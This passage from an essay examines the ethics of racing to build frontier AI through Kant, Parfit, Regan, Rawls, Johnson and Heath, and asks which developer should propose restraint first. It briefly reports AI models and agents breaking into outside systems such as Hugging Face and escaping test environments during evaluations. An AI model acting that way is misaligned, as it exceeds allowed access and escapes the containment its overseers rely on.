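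Parfit (2017) saw a deeper problem and argued that whether an act is wrong cannot depend on the policy behind it. His example is an egoist who keeps his promises and pays his debts to protect his reputation. The egoist's policy sometimes leads him to act wrongly, but paying his debts is not wrong. Similarly, a company that publishes useful safety research to justify racing has still done something good. The test is therefore better suited to examining the company's case for racing than to judging everything it does.

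### If one company really is safer

One developer's confidence in itself may be justified. That would break the symmetry in Roemer's example and be a reason to prefer that this developer finish first. It would not settle whether the developer should race, because its speed also affects how fast the others go.

Suppose a rival would run a 10 percent risk of disaster when working without pressure and a 20 percent risk when hurrying. A careful company would run only a 10 percent risk even in a hurry. If the careful company joins the race, the rival hurries, and each is equally likely to finish first, the overall risk is 15 percent. Joining therefore lowers the risk from 20 percent to 15 if the rival was going to hurry anyway. But if the careful company's arrival made the rival hurry, joining raises the risk from 10 percent to 15, even though the newcomer runs half the risk of its hurried rival.

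Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He concedes that Anthropic has made many mistakes but still believes its record justifies its strategy. Showing that he is right would require knowing how much of rivals' speed is a response to Anthropic, which is much harder to measure than how careful Anthropic is.

### When the others keep racing

Universalization has a well-known weakness. In *On What Matters*, Derek Parfit argued that it can lead people to act as though everyone were complying when some are not. Perl's *Some Question-Begging Objections to Rule Consequentialism* quotes Parfit's complaint that Kant's formula can require acts that "make things go very badly, and for no good reason." Parfit's standard example is pacifism. If everyone followed it, the world would be peaceful, but when some people are violent, a pacifist cannot protect the victims.

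The objection is serious for developers. In the two-lab example, a lab that stops while its rival races gets −3, but it would get −2 if it raced too. Korsgaard herself says that Kant's theory is least helpful and least plausible when other people have already introduced evil into the situation, as when a murderer at the door asks where his victim is hiding. Switching to another ethical theory might not avoid the difficulty. In *The ideal worlds objection*, Rumbold (2024) finds that the objection also threatens rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best results, and T. M. Scanlon's contractualism.

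Because the racing maxim fails the test, "so that careful people hold the lead" is not a good enough reason to match rivals' speed. But that failure does not oblige anyone to stop alone. A company may still compete if it has a maxim that passes.

### A maxim that survives

A better maxim is "We will compete only while working for a limit on everyone that we would accept ourselves." If every developer acted on this, they would all be pressing for a limit. They could still disagree about the terms, but they would have a good chance of ending the race, which is the maxim's purpose.

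If every developer succeeded in securing a limit, nobody would still be competing in the old way or lobbying for one. That would fulfill the purpose of the lobbying rather than defeat it. Korsgaard makes a similar point about helping the poor. If everyone helped them, there would be no poverty left and nobody to help, which is what the helpers were trying to achieve.

The words "that we would accept ourselves" are essential because if every developer lobbied for limits that bound only its rivals, each proposal would face opposition from all the other developers and no limit would result. In his third step, Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The cooperation could be an offer of mutual restraint, but the controls are one-sided, even if there may be good reasons for them.

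A conditional maxim can also pass this test too easily. Podgorski's *Wouldn't it be Nice?* repeats Parfit's point that "be pacifist unless someone else is violent first, and then do X" does as well as pacifism for any X, including killing as many people as possible. If everyone complies, nobody is violent first, so X never happens. A developer's promise to hold back unless others race, and to abandon every precaution if they do, would pass for the same reason.

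Parfit's remedy was to examine how well a rule works at every level of compliance, including when many people ignore it. The table does this for the two labs, leaving out the cost of lobbying.

| Policy | Payoff if both labs follow it | Payoff if one follows it and the other always races |
|---|---|---|
| Always stop | 0 | −3 |
| Always race | −2 | −2 |
| Compete, but work for a shared limit and accept it | −2 until the limit takes effect, then 0 | −2 |

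The conditional policy does no worse than racing when the rival is stubborn, and it eventually does as well as stopping when the rival is willing. Abandoning every precaution would do worse than either when the rival is stubborn, because it would add to the danger. The conditional policy may also do better than −2 against a stubborn rival, since a binding rule could stop that rival too. The policy is weakest before the limit takes effect. If a disaster is likely in that time, promising to accept a limit later will not be enough. A company could also exploit the delay by lobbying just hard enough to look sincere.

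Podgorski thinks Parfit's remedy also fails, because it still lets merely possible worlds determine what people should do in this one. He imagines a device that would produce enormous benefits if everyone did a jumping jack at noon, in a world where nobody can make that happen. The device should not affect anyone's plans, yet under a theory that ranks rules by the results of universal adoption, it could determine what people should do. Perl defends rule consequentialism against related objections but accepts this kind as legitimate.

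The conditional maxim does not depend on winning that argument. A developer that works for a shared limit while it competes gives up little speed and may help bring one about in the actual world. Donald Regan's theory of cooperation likewise starts from who is actually willing to cooperate.

### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei uses "Race to the Top" to mean showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to spread them. He says people misunderstand the phrase if they take it to mean "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI." His main example is hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a good practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

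Taken on its own, the strategy of adopting good practices so that rivals will adopt them too passes the test easily. If every developer followed it, good practices would spread, as intended. The test cannot establish whether rivals really copy each other this way, which is a factual question.

Speed complicates the race to the top. Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, because it can pull the others along with more force. Each developer therefore has a reason to try to lead, and if they all try, they are back in an ordinary race. This is the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's main criticism. He argues that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that it induces others to run both races. He also considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, so in his view the spread of its practices does little to make up for the extra speed.

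The strength of that second objection depends on how much safer good engineering can make AI. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small. thezvi agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models, but he does not expect careful operation to be enough for superintelligence.

His other point does not depend on that disagreement. Amodei acknowledges in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and thezvi replies that Anthropic could therefore run it from second place or a tie for first. A company in second place can publish its safety methods, and its recruits can tell other companies why they chose it. It would lose some influence by letting a rival go ahead, but it has to weigh that loss against how much trying to stay in front speeds up the race for everyone.

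## Cooperative utilitarianism and readiness to join whoever is willing

A developer may defend racing on consequentialist grounds, judging the act by its results rather than by any maxim. It may argue that its rivals will race whatever it does, so the world will be better off if it races too. Every developer that argues this way may be right, and yet together they may produce a far worse outcome than they could have had.

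### The two-button case

In *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980), the philosopher Donald Regan imagined two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button and cannot influence each other. If both push, the world is worth 10 units. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth 0.

In the table, two labs replace them, and holding back replaces pushing. Suppose a lab that holds back alone does harm, because the other pulls far ahead and nobody is close enough to check its work. The numbers measure how good the outcome is for everyone, and both labs want the highest number.

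| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Lab A races** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose both race. Given that B is racing, A would lower the value of the outcome from 6 to 0 by holding back, so A is right to race. The same is true of B. Each has done the best it could given the other's conduct, but together they have achieved 4 units less than if both had held back.

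Act utilitarianism holds that an act is right if no other act open to the agent would have had better results. By this standard, both labs act rightly here, and they would also act rightly if both held back. Regan calls the theory indeterminate because agents who all follow it may or may not reach the best outcome.

Nobody in the example is selfish or misinformed. A company can therefore be sincere, judge its rivals correctly, and still help produce a bad joint result.

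Regan considered several ways out. One is that both should obviously push. He agreed, but pointed out that act utilitarianism does not make this obvious, since neither violates it by failing to push. Another is for each lab to treat its rival as equally likely to hold back or race. Holding back is then worth 5 on average and racing 3, so both hold back. But this works only by luck. If A's holding back alone were worth 5 instead of 0, A would still hold back, but B would race, expecting 5.5 from racing and 5 from holding back. The outcome would be worth 5, less than if both had raced.

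An agreement may not help two labs that each treat the other's conduct as fixed. If both break it, each has again done the best it could given the other's breach. Regan argued that people often need to be cooperating already before an agreement is useful to them.

### What counts as cooperating

Regan's own theory, cooperative utilitarianism, is that each agent ought to "co-operate, with whoever else is co-operating," to produce the best results possible given what the non-cooperators do. Its main attraction is what he called adaptability. The agents who satisfy the theory, however many there are, are certain to produce the best results they could as a group, given how the rest behave.

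Regan proved that no theory can have this property if it only specifies which act to perform. Cooperative utilitarianism therefore also requires certain attitudes and beliefs. If Poof pushed his button because he wrongly thought it would profit him, Whiff would push too and the world would get its 10 units. Regan denied that the two would have cooperated.

The distinction matters when one lab is trying to judge whether another would cooperate. A rival that slows down because its chips are late is behaving just as a cooperator would, but its slowdown is no evidence that it would join a plan, and it will probably speed up once the chips arrive.

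As in an assurance game, cooperators also need to know that the others are willing and that the others know the same of them. In principle, this requirement could extend through endless levels of beliefs about beliefs. Regan required only that the parties have a few correct beliefs about the situation and one another's motives, and no false beliefs at higher levels.

### The procedure as a developer would follow it

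The theory comes with a procedure, which a developer could follow in five stages.

1. Hold yourself ready. Before knowing whether anyone will join, a lab works out which training runs it could postpone, who has the authority to postpone them and which contracts stand in the way. It then says publicly which limits it would accept. A company that would need a year to arrange a pause is not ready for one, however willing its chief executive may be.
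2. Identify the others who are ready. Regan's method is to begin by treating everyone as a possible cooperator and then to remove those who turn out not to be. A lab should therefore put the same specific question to every rival, including those it distrusts, through whatever channel the law allows. Which limits would you keep if these companies kept them too? Altman's reply to Amodei answers that question on one point, evaluators, while Hassabis's calls for a second question.
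3. Settle the best joint plan, given the unwilling. This requires an estimate of what the unwilling will do and how they would respond to pressure. The plan can include lobbying together for a law that would bind them.
4. Check again. Some members may have dropped out, or may have agreed to a different plan from the one the others had in mind. The rest remove them, work out the best plan for the smaller group and repeat the check.
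5. Act. Each lab does its part in the latest plan, even if it would have preferred an earlier one.

Regan accepted that the full procedure is too complicated for daily life, so he recommended a single pass through the stages, with rules of thumb. He also admitted that his guarantee ignores the time and effort the procedure itself takes. For companies only months apart in development, a long round of consultation could use up much of the time they hoped to gain.

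The procedure also doesn't specify when the checking should end. If one member starts another round, the others must join it, and they must all stop together. A developer that wanted to keep racing could use this as an excuse to delay for a long time, always waiting for one more assurance. Before they begin, willing labs should probably set a date for the last check.

### Three willing labs out of five

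Suppose two of five labs will race no matter what. The other three can race, stop completely or adopt partial restraint. Under partial restraint, they keep training models but stop using the newest ones for unsupervised AI research, and they pool their safety work. The scores below are again invented and measure how good each outcome is for everyone. If all five race, the score is 40.

| Labs taking part, while the rest race | Full stop | Partial restraint |
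|---|---|---|
| Five | 100 | 70 |
| Three | 20 | 55 |
| Two | 25 | 38 |
| One | 30 | 35 |

A full stop by all five labs would be best, but it is not available. If only the three willing labs stop, they leave the lead to the two least careful ones, and the score falls to 20. If each of the three assumes the others will race, partial restraint on its own would lower the score from 40 to 35, so all three race. They have to consider what the three could do together to see that joint partial restraint would raise the score to 55.

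The fourth stage matters here too. If one of the three companies was never willing, the other two would score 38 by partial restraint but 40 by racing. Under Regan's theory they should then go back to competing or look for a plan that suits two, so one company's reluctance can undo the restraint of others who were willing.

Much depends on the estimates, and a lab that wants to race can choose pessimistic ones. If it claimed that partial restraint by three labs is worth 39 instead of 55, its refusal to join would look principled. Anyone judging the refusal should ask how the lab reached that figure and whether it used similar figures when it stood to gain from restraint.

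Regan gives an example in which restraint by the willing is pointless. A thousand people have a reason to cross a lawn that can stand about a hundred crossings. If 500 selfish people cross regardless and do all the damage that can be done, the other 500 may as well cross too.

Whether AI resembles the lawn depends on the source of the danger. If the worry is that somebody will eventually build a particular system, two unwilling labs may be enough to build it. But if each racing lab runs an independent 10 percent risk of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one disaster is about 41 percent with five labs racing and 19 percent with two. Anthropic and OpenAI have each had models break into outside systems during evaluations, which suggests that at least some of the danger grows with the number of labs racing. To that extent, three labs can reduce the danger considerably by holding back,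 even if the other two keep racing.

The willing may also have to settle for a plan that is not the best. In another of Regan's examples, two people can coordinate on either of two plans worth 3 or on a third worth 2, and they get nothing if their choices differ. If nothing distinguishes the two better plans, aiming for one succeeds half the time and is worth 1.5 on average. The plan worth 2 is the better target because there is no other plan like it to confuse it with. Labs that cannot freely discuss details might likewise do better with a crude limit that everyone recognizes than with one of several finely tuned schemes.

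### Other accounts of acting as part of a group

Derek Parfit argued against the "it makes no difference" excuse in *Reasons and Persons*, in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. If two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither shot changes whether he dies. Parfit concluded that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Two labs that would each have caused a disaster alone cannot both escape blame by saying that the other would have caused it anyway.

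He also rejected the idea that people who produce a benefit together should each count an equal share of it. In Regan's example, sixty people are needed to produce 50 units of good, and 59 have joined. The last person could do 1 unit of good elsewhere. A sixtieth of 50 is less than 1, so someone counting shares would stay away and the 50 units would be lost. A developer whose consent would complete a coalition should likewise count the whole gain from joining.

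Regan's theory gives a lab a reason to play its part in a joint plan only if enough others are willing. In *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, Woodard (2003) calls this the willingness requirement and rejects it. A group-based reason is a reason to do something because it is part of a good pattern of action by a group. Woodard believes people can have such reasons even when the rest of the group will not cooperate. He later developed this position in the book *Reasons, Patterns, and Cooperation*.

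Woodard's main case, which he takes from Bernard Williams, is George, a young chemist with a family to support. George's only job offer is in chemical weapons research, which he abhors. If he refuses, someone equally able will take the job. Woodard thinks it would be rational for George to refuse, because refusing is George's part in a general moratorium that chemists could bring about but won't.

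A lab that says "if we don't build it, someone else will" is in much the same position. On Woodard's view, the lab may be right about this and still have a reason to refuse. But he thinks the ordinary consequences also count, so a lab may have stronger reasons to continue if holding back alone would be reckless.

It is hard to explain how a moratorium that will never happen can give anyone a reason to act now. Woodard answers that unrealized possibilities affect the value of actual choices all the time. For example, taking an umbrella is worth less if the rain would have missed you anyway. That comparison is not quite convincing, because the walker could have left the umbrella at home, whereas George cannot bring about a moratorium. Podgorski's objection to letting merely possible worlds settle what people should do seems to apply here too. Woodard's argument may explain why some researchers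 feel they should refuse to take part, but it is a weak basis for demanding that a company stop alone.

Team reasoning is a related idea from economics, associated with Michael Bacharach, Natalie Gold and Robert Sugden. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?" before "What should I do?" and then does their part. Team reasoning explains why nearly everyone sees that Whiff and Poof should push. Bacharach thought that people reason this way when they identify with a group, while in Sugden's version they also need some assurance that the others are reasoning this way too.

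Regan's theory requires agents to aim at the good of everyone, while team reasoning allows a team to aim only at the good of its members. Five labs could ask what would be best for the five of them and decide to keep prices high. A developer that speaks of what "we" should do should make clear whether it means the industry or the public.

As Woodard reports, Bacharach noticed that the indeterminacy can return when a group deals with outsiders. If American labs formed one team and Chinese labs another, each team might correctly decide to race because the other was racing, and the problem would only have shifted from labs within each country to the two national teams.

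### Whether the theory asks too much or too little

Readiness is hard to observe, and Regan's theory makes no allowance for honest mistakes. Sobel (2010), in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation*, describes the theories Regan deals with as "fully objective," meaning that people's obligations do not depend on their possibly faulty beliefs. A lab that carefully but wrongly concludes that a rival is unwilling has failed to satisfy the theory, though it would be unfair to blame the lab for that. A fairer test is whether the lab went through the stages in good faith, which includes asking the rival.

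Some rivals might be willing to cooperate only as long as nobody relies on them. Regan discussed such people briefly, thought them rare, and was unsure what to do about them. They may be fairly common among competing companies if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Those willing to cooperate should not make a plan that depends on such a company, although they may still be able to bind it by law.

A defender of act utilitarianism can reply that none of this additional theory is needed. Proposing a limit is itself an act, so if it is likely to change what rivals do, its good effects already count in its favor. Regan concedes that act utilitarians must try to influence others and make useful agreements. He even says that the competing versions of utilitarianism tend to converge in practice.

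The reply works well when one proposal is likely to draw a response, as Amodei's did within hours, but less well when a proposal will succeed only if several labs back it. If a lab that speaks up alone just loses investors, each lab may be right to stay silent given the silence of the others, as in the two-button example. Hayward (2023), in *Doing Our “Best”?*, doubts more broadly whether act-utilitarian reasoning gives an individual reason to pursue political reform at all. A lab that follows Regan has to be ready to join others before it knows that speaking up will be worthwhile.

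If nobody else is ready to cooperate, the theory adds much less. The lab should then do whatever has the best results given what everyone else is doing, which Regan calls "co-operating with the empty class." That could mean racing, slowing down if the lab's own speed is adding to the danger, or trying to change its rivals' minds.

He borrows an image from the philosopher Colin Strang, of a lifeboat that needs two people to launch it. A lone volunteer "can only stand and wait," but must stay by the boat. A developer whose rivals won't join a pause should keep its plans for one up to date and ask them again when their leaders or circumstances change. If it has let those plans lapse by the time a rival is willing, it can no longer claim that the lack of a partner was all that stopped it from pausing.

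## The duty to help create just institutions

Regan's theory requires little of a developer while none of its rivals will cooperate. But other philosophers hold that people who lack an institution they need must help create it, even if they have made no promises and have no partners yet.

### Rawls's natural duty of justice

The best-known version of this duty is the natural duty of justice, which Rawls (1999) considers fundamental in *A Theory of Justice*. It requires people to support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. It also requires them to further just arrangements that do not exist yet, "at least when this can be done without too much cost to ourselves."

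Rawls calls the duty natural because it binds people regardless of what they have agreed to, and because they owe it to everyone. A developer therefore has the duty even if it never signed an agreement. To justify the duty, Rawls imagines people choosing principles for their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They would want just institutions to last, and the simplest way to secure that is to require everyone to support those institutions. Someone who did not know whether they would be a laboratory's shareholder or a patient in a hospital that its AI agents could disable would probably also want the laboratory to help set up safety rules.

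Rawls wrote about persons, but companies can have duties too. In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini includes corporations among the collective agents that can typically deliberate about moral reasons and act on them.

In *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, Klosko finds Rawls's arguments for this duty sketchy and unsatisfactory as a basis for what citizens owe their state. Kant argues for a similar duty on different grounds.

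### Kant on leaving the state of nature

In the *Doctrine of Right* (1797), Kant claims that people who cannot avoid living side by side must leave the state of nature, where no public authority governs them, and submit together to public law. He thinks they may force one another to do so.

*Force and Freedom* (Ripstein 2009) points out that Kant bases this claim on a problem that even well-meaning people would have. Each person would have only their own judgment about who is entitled to what, and nobody else would have to accept it. Hobbes and Locke relied instead on people's selfishness or limited knowledge. By Kant's reasoning, five careful and public-spirited developers would still need a common rule, because without one each company decides for itself how much risk it may impose on everybody else.

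Kant also holds that nobody has to leave others' possessions alone unless the others give an equal assurance of restraint. He combines this with a duty to leave the state of nature, so people who lack assurance must help set up an authority that can provide it. Without that duty, his claim about assurance would seem to permit racing. On this view, a developer that refuses to slow down because it cannot trust its rivals must, for that same reason, work for a binding rule.

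The permission is also limited, because the public is not among the competitors withholding assurance from one another. A rival's refusal to hold back may excuse a developer's conduct toward that rival without excusing the risk to the public.

Kant's argument fits AI only in part. Developers already live under governments with legislatures and courts, so at home they lack only one particular law. American and Chinese developers are closer to his case because they have no common authority over them. Some philosophers think the argument fails altogether. Slenzok and Trzcionka (2025), in *Kant and the Duty to Stay in the State of Nature*, contend that Kant's idea of provisional ownership, meaning property held before there is a state, is logically impossible and so cannot create a duty to submit to a state.

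### Johnson's argument from the commons

The philosopher Baylor Johnson argues, without relying on any theory of the state, that people have a duty to organize. His *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (2003) starts from Garrett Hardin's parable of herders who share a pasture. A herder who adds an animal keeps all the profit from it, but all the herders share the damage to the grass. If there are 1,000 animals on the pasture, a herder who removes one loses 1 unit of profit and gets back about a thousandth of a unit through better grazing.

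1. No single herder uses enough grass to harm the pasture. Only the total does harm.
2. The only reason for one herder to cut back alone is therefore to help save the pasture.
3. Cutting back alone has no reasonable chance of saving it, because other herders can graze their animals on whatever grass it spares, and every herder knows this.
4. Nobody has to make a costly sacrifice that cannot achieve its purpose, so no herder has to cut back alone.
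5. People do have a general obligation to promote the common good, and a collective agreement might save the pasture. Rivals cannot seize the benefits of organizing as they can seize spared grass.
6. Each herder's first obligation is therefore to work for an agreement and, once it is in force, to keep to it even if some others cheat.

Johnson usually uses "agreement" to mean a law or a treaty with monitoring and penalties. He calls the duty to work for such an agreement "imperfect", in Kant's sense, because nobody can specify exactly how much time and effort it requires.

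He also applies the argument to companies. He does not expect them to adopt costly protections that would put them at a competitive disadvantage, but he thinks firms that actively oppose rules that would apply to everyone deserve condemnation. In a note, he adds that defeating an expected rule hurts the companies that prepared for it early, because the market will not normally repay what they spent.

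In Johnson's hardest case, people throw pebbles onto a pile that is crushing an innocent person. No single pebble does harm and no one thrower can save the victim, yet throwing a pebble seems wrong. His main answer is that people already agree, as part of ordinary morality, not to contribute to an innocent person's death, but they have no such agreement about a pasture that has only recently become overcrowded.

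AI development partly resembles both cases. There is no agreement on how fast a company may train models, but everyone has agreed not to help kill people. If the dangers are as grave as some developers say, racing is more like throwing pebbles than grazing sheep, and the lack of an agreement on speed is a weaker excuse for it.

### Does the organizer also have to cut back?

Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson that people who work for a collective solution to climate change should also reduce their own emissions. As Hedberg (2018) reconstructs her argument in *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, integrity requires people's personal conduct to fit their political commitments, so there is something wrong with a climate activist who is careless about her own emissions. Personal restraint also shows others that the commitment is serious.

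Hedberg makes an exception for people who are already doing all that anyone could reasonably expect. He also excuses emissions that serve the campaign against climate change, such as those from Al Gore's travels to raise awareness. Amodei could make a similar case for Anthropic, since he believes that a leading company has more influence over the others. But the exception would cover only as much frontier work as that influence requires. One developer's progress also pressures its rivals to speed up, whereas Gore's flights did not make others fly more.

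Johnson (2011), in *The Possibility of a Joint Communiqué*, conceded that people must make limited reductions in support of their main duty to organize, though they need not cut as far as a fair scheme would require of everyone. Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, answered that individual restraint can do more than he allowed. People communicate something to others by restraining themselves, and this can make a collective problem easier to solve, because people are more willing to cooperate when they expect others to. By then the two agreed that individuals owe some restraint and disagreed mainly about how much it achieves.

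Others demand less of individuals. In *It's Not My Fault*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2005) surveyed candidate moral principles and found no defensible one that obliges individuals to reduce their emissions. He denied that driving a gas-guzzling car for fun is immoral, though he allowed that it might be morally better not to. Even so, Hedberg counts him with Johnson among those who accept a duty to seek a political solution.

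Elizabeth Cripps also ranks promotional duties first, because she finds that promoting collective action is generally more effective, efficient and fair than acting as if a collective scheme already existed. She thinks personal cuts still matter when people would otherwise dismiss the campaigner as a hypocrite. The duty to promote a shared solution therefore has the support of philosophers who disagree sharply about whether anyone must cut back alone.

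In *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, Kahn agrees with Johnson but argues that people also have a duty to take reasonable precautions against harms to which they would otherwise contribute, including trying to establish a collective solution. On her account, a developer that works for limits is fulfilling a duty to guard against harm it would otherwise help cause, which is stricter than a duty to promote the common good.

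### How developers differ from herders

Johnson says his argument does not apply to anyone who can damage the commons alone. He contrasts overgrazing with murder, which people must refrain from whatever others do, because each murder has its own victim. A frontier developer can do serious damage alone, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without help from any other company's models. A developer therefore cannot use Johnson's argument to excuse a training run that is dangerous in itself.

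The small number of developers matters too. If five equal companies shared a danger that threatened only themselves, each would get back about a fifth of the benefit of its own restraint, while the herder gets back a thousandth. In reality most of the danger falls on the public, so restraint may still be against the company's interest. But one company out of five can noticeably reduce the total danger.

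Developers can also organize more easily than the herders in Johnson's model of the tragedy of the commons, a game in which herders can communicate only by grazing more or less. The leaders of three rival companies answered Amodei's proposal within a day, so a developer can hardly claim that it has no way to raise the subject.

The comparison still holds in one respect, because a developer that slows down may lose customers and engineers to its rivals, much as other herders' sheep eat the grass that one herder spares. Johnson's reasoning is therefore more persuasive about the industry's overall pace, which no single company controls, than about a particular hazardous model, which is under its developer's control.

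### What a competing company may not do

The duty could seem to conflict with ordinary business competition. The philosopher Joseph Heath defends hard competition but puts limits on it. According to a review of his book *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Heath does not think the golden rule applies between competitors. For example, a gas station owner can cut prices without asking how the owner across the street will feel.

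Society accepts this kind of rivalry because it tends to make markets efficient. Economists call an outcome Pareto-efficient when nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Markets fall short of this when, for example, a company can impose costs on outsiders or hide what it knows from its customers. Heath argues that a company that profits from such failures undermines the social benefits that justify seeking profit. The table lists some of his rules for companies, each with an application to AI.

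| Heath's rule | What it could mean for a frontier developer |
|---|---|
| Minimize harm to outsiders | Pay for precautions that protect people who never bought the product |
| Reduce gaps in information | Tell regulators what unreleased models can do and how they have failed |
| Do not erect barriers to entry | Do not draft safety rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow |
| Do not oppose regulation that corrects market failures | Do not lobby against fair limits on dangerous development |
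| Do not game the rules | Do not split up a training run to stay below a legal threshold |

The rule about barriers to entry addresses Sacks's complaint that large laboratories can absorb costs that small ones cannot. A developer that used safety law to shut out small competitors would be exploiting a market failure it had created.

None of these rules requires a company to campaign for regulation. A developer that stayed silent while others fought over a bill could still meet Heath's requirements, so the positive duty to help create just institutions has to come from arguments like those of Rawls, Johnson and Kahn.

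The reviewer asks why a company would care about efficiency when it could lawfully make more money. Other critics doubt that the market failures approach works in real markets. Endörfer and Larue argue in *What's the Point of Efficiency?* that it fails to rule out significant harms even under perfect competition, and that it demands either too much or too little in real conditions. Steinberg (2017) raises a similar doubt in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*. A developer that followed every rule while its rivals followed none might well go out of business. But this is a weak objection to the rule against blocking regulation, because a law that binds every developer does not put the scrupulous one at a disadvantage.

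### How much cost is too much

Rawls holds that people have no duty to bring about a great good when doing so would require considerable sacrifice from them. Whether this excuses a developer depends on which sacrifice the developer is citing.

A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford to propose limits and lobby for them. If its annual revenue were $50 billion, spending $50 million a year on drafting, testimony and advocacy would take 0.1 percent of it. Executives' time is scarcer than money, but they already spend a good deal of it on legislation that affects their business.

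Complying with the limits could cost a developer far more than helping to create them, but not all of that cost should count against the duty to help. Rawls applies his proviso about cost to establishing just institutions, not to complying with them. Rivals would have to bear the limits too, and a fair rule would never have allowed much of the lost profit. If the full cost counted, a factory owner could escape any duty to support a pollution law by pointing to the money he saves by dumping waste.

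A developer might also anger investors or the White House. In the case of the pebble throwers, Johnson thinks that giving up a reward excuses very little, while a grave loss to oneself or one's dependents excuses more. A lower share price is usually a smaller reward, whereas a credible threat to the company's survival would be a grave loss. Cripps similarly says that nobody has to live in poverty for the sake of collective action, but that people may deserve blame for refusing to give up expensive coffee. Anthropic is far from comparable hardship after its record share sale.

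If Kahn is right that the duty is one of precaution, cost is an even weaker excuse, because a company that cannot afford to guard against a danger can stop creating it.

Rivals' conduct can also reduce what a developer owes. Valentini argues that justice normally requires people to do only their fair share of building or reforming institutions, and nothing when other people's refusal makes the effort foreseeably pointless. Her example is a shopkeeper who would have to delay refurbishing his shop to support a reform that he is virtually certain will fail. She writes about poverty, but her reasoning applies to AI developers too. She mentions a person's capacity, benefits from the existing injustice and part in causing it as possible bases for a fair share. A frontier developer's share would be large on any of these bases.

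Valentini adds that doubting success does not by itself excuse people from trying. They should signal that they are willing to do their share, because if everyone stays silent, they can all come to believe that nobody is willing. She also thinks that people who are spared the burdens of justice can do more out of beneficence, the duty to help others with one's own resources. A developer that keeps racing because its rivals will not stop, and so keeps the revenue, could therefore owe more in other ways, such as funding safety research that anyone can use.

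### Companies that help to write their own law

The more a company spends on fulfilling this duty, the more it may distort the democratic process it is trying to influence. Rawls requires that citizens' freedom to influence legislation have "fair value", so that wealth does not decide who gets a hearing. He also thinks lawmakers should look for the best policy rather than settle a contest between interests. A rich developer that proposes its own bill and backs it with a large lobbying budget threatens both ideals. Kant's argument supports the same concern, because if one company in effect wrote the law for everyone, they would again be subject to that company's judgment.

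Keeping companies out of the discussion would also be a mistake, because they know things about their models that legislators need to know. A developer can offer evidence and proposals while leaving the decision to elected officials. It should publish what it sends them, disclose how it would gain from its proposals, and comply if they choose a stricter rule. Rawls says that citizens accept the result of a vote as binding but "do not submit their judgment to it." A developer that loses a vote may therefore keep arguing for a different law, but Rawls's duty of civility forbids it to exploit the inevitable loopholes in the current one.

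An AI developer can also help legislators without drowning out other voices. It can provide testimony, technical staff and access to test results, which inform legislators without adding to spending on advertising and campaigns. Whoever writes the first draft will still have some power over which options get discussed. Legislators can limit that power by asking smaller companies and independent researchers for drafts of their own.

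## Deciding who should propose restraint first

Even if every frontier developer must help create limits, each can wait for another to begin. The company with the most capable model is the natural candidate to go first. Four reasons favor choosing it, though some of them better support a duty to hold back or to warn people than a duty to propose limits.

### Why the leader might have to speak

Amodei concedes that a company that is ahead speeds up the field as well as gaining more influence over it. If that influence is what justifies the extra speed, a leader that never uses it to seek limits has only made the race faster. A close follower shares the responsibility because, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, it adds to the pressure to cut corners.

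The leader can also give up some of its head start for safety. thezvi makes this point about countries, agreeing with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions. But a company can publish terms without delaying any training runs. A head start is therefore a reason for the leader to hold back first, and has little to do with who should propose restraint first.

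The head of any of the five large American developers could probably get a hearing for a proposal of restraint, whether or not their company is in the lead. When Amodei proposed a slowdown in September, his rivals answered within hours, and Stan (2026) remarked in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry reacted to one executive's blog post as if it were American government policy. Anthropic's rank probably had little to do with this, since OpenAI had just launched a new flagship model.

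The best reason for the leader to propose restraint first is that it will usually be the first to reach dangerous capabilities. It may discover a danger in its own tests that no other company knows about, so no other company can give the warning. If its rivals are seven weeks behind, officials get at most seven weeks' notice before the rivals catch up, and only if the leader speaks at once. This duty depends on what a company knows, which may not match its public rank. A company with an alarming unreleased model may rank second or third on public tests, and a developer whose agents have just broken out of a test environment has something to report whatever its rank.

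### Why rivals distrust whoever speaks

Suppose the leader is seven weeks ahead and all developers stop building new models for a year. When the pause ends, the leader is still seven weeks ahead and has spent the year selling the best model. Its rivals can reasonably suspect that it wanted the pause to preserve its lead.

When a developer that is behind proposes restraint, it looks like an attempt to catch up. In 2023, Elon Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. He founded xAI the same year, so a pause at OpenAI would have helped him whether or not he was sincere.

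Chinese officials and newspapers suspected Amodei of trying to preserve the American lead. The commerce ministry called his September essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony in AI," according to Stan. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted in the state-run Global Times, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily comparing the American companies to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. But China Daily also said that China and the United States should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone.

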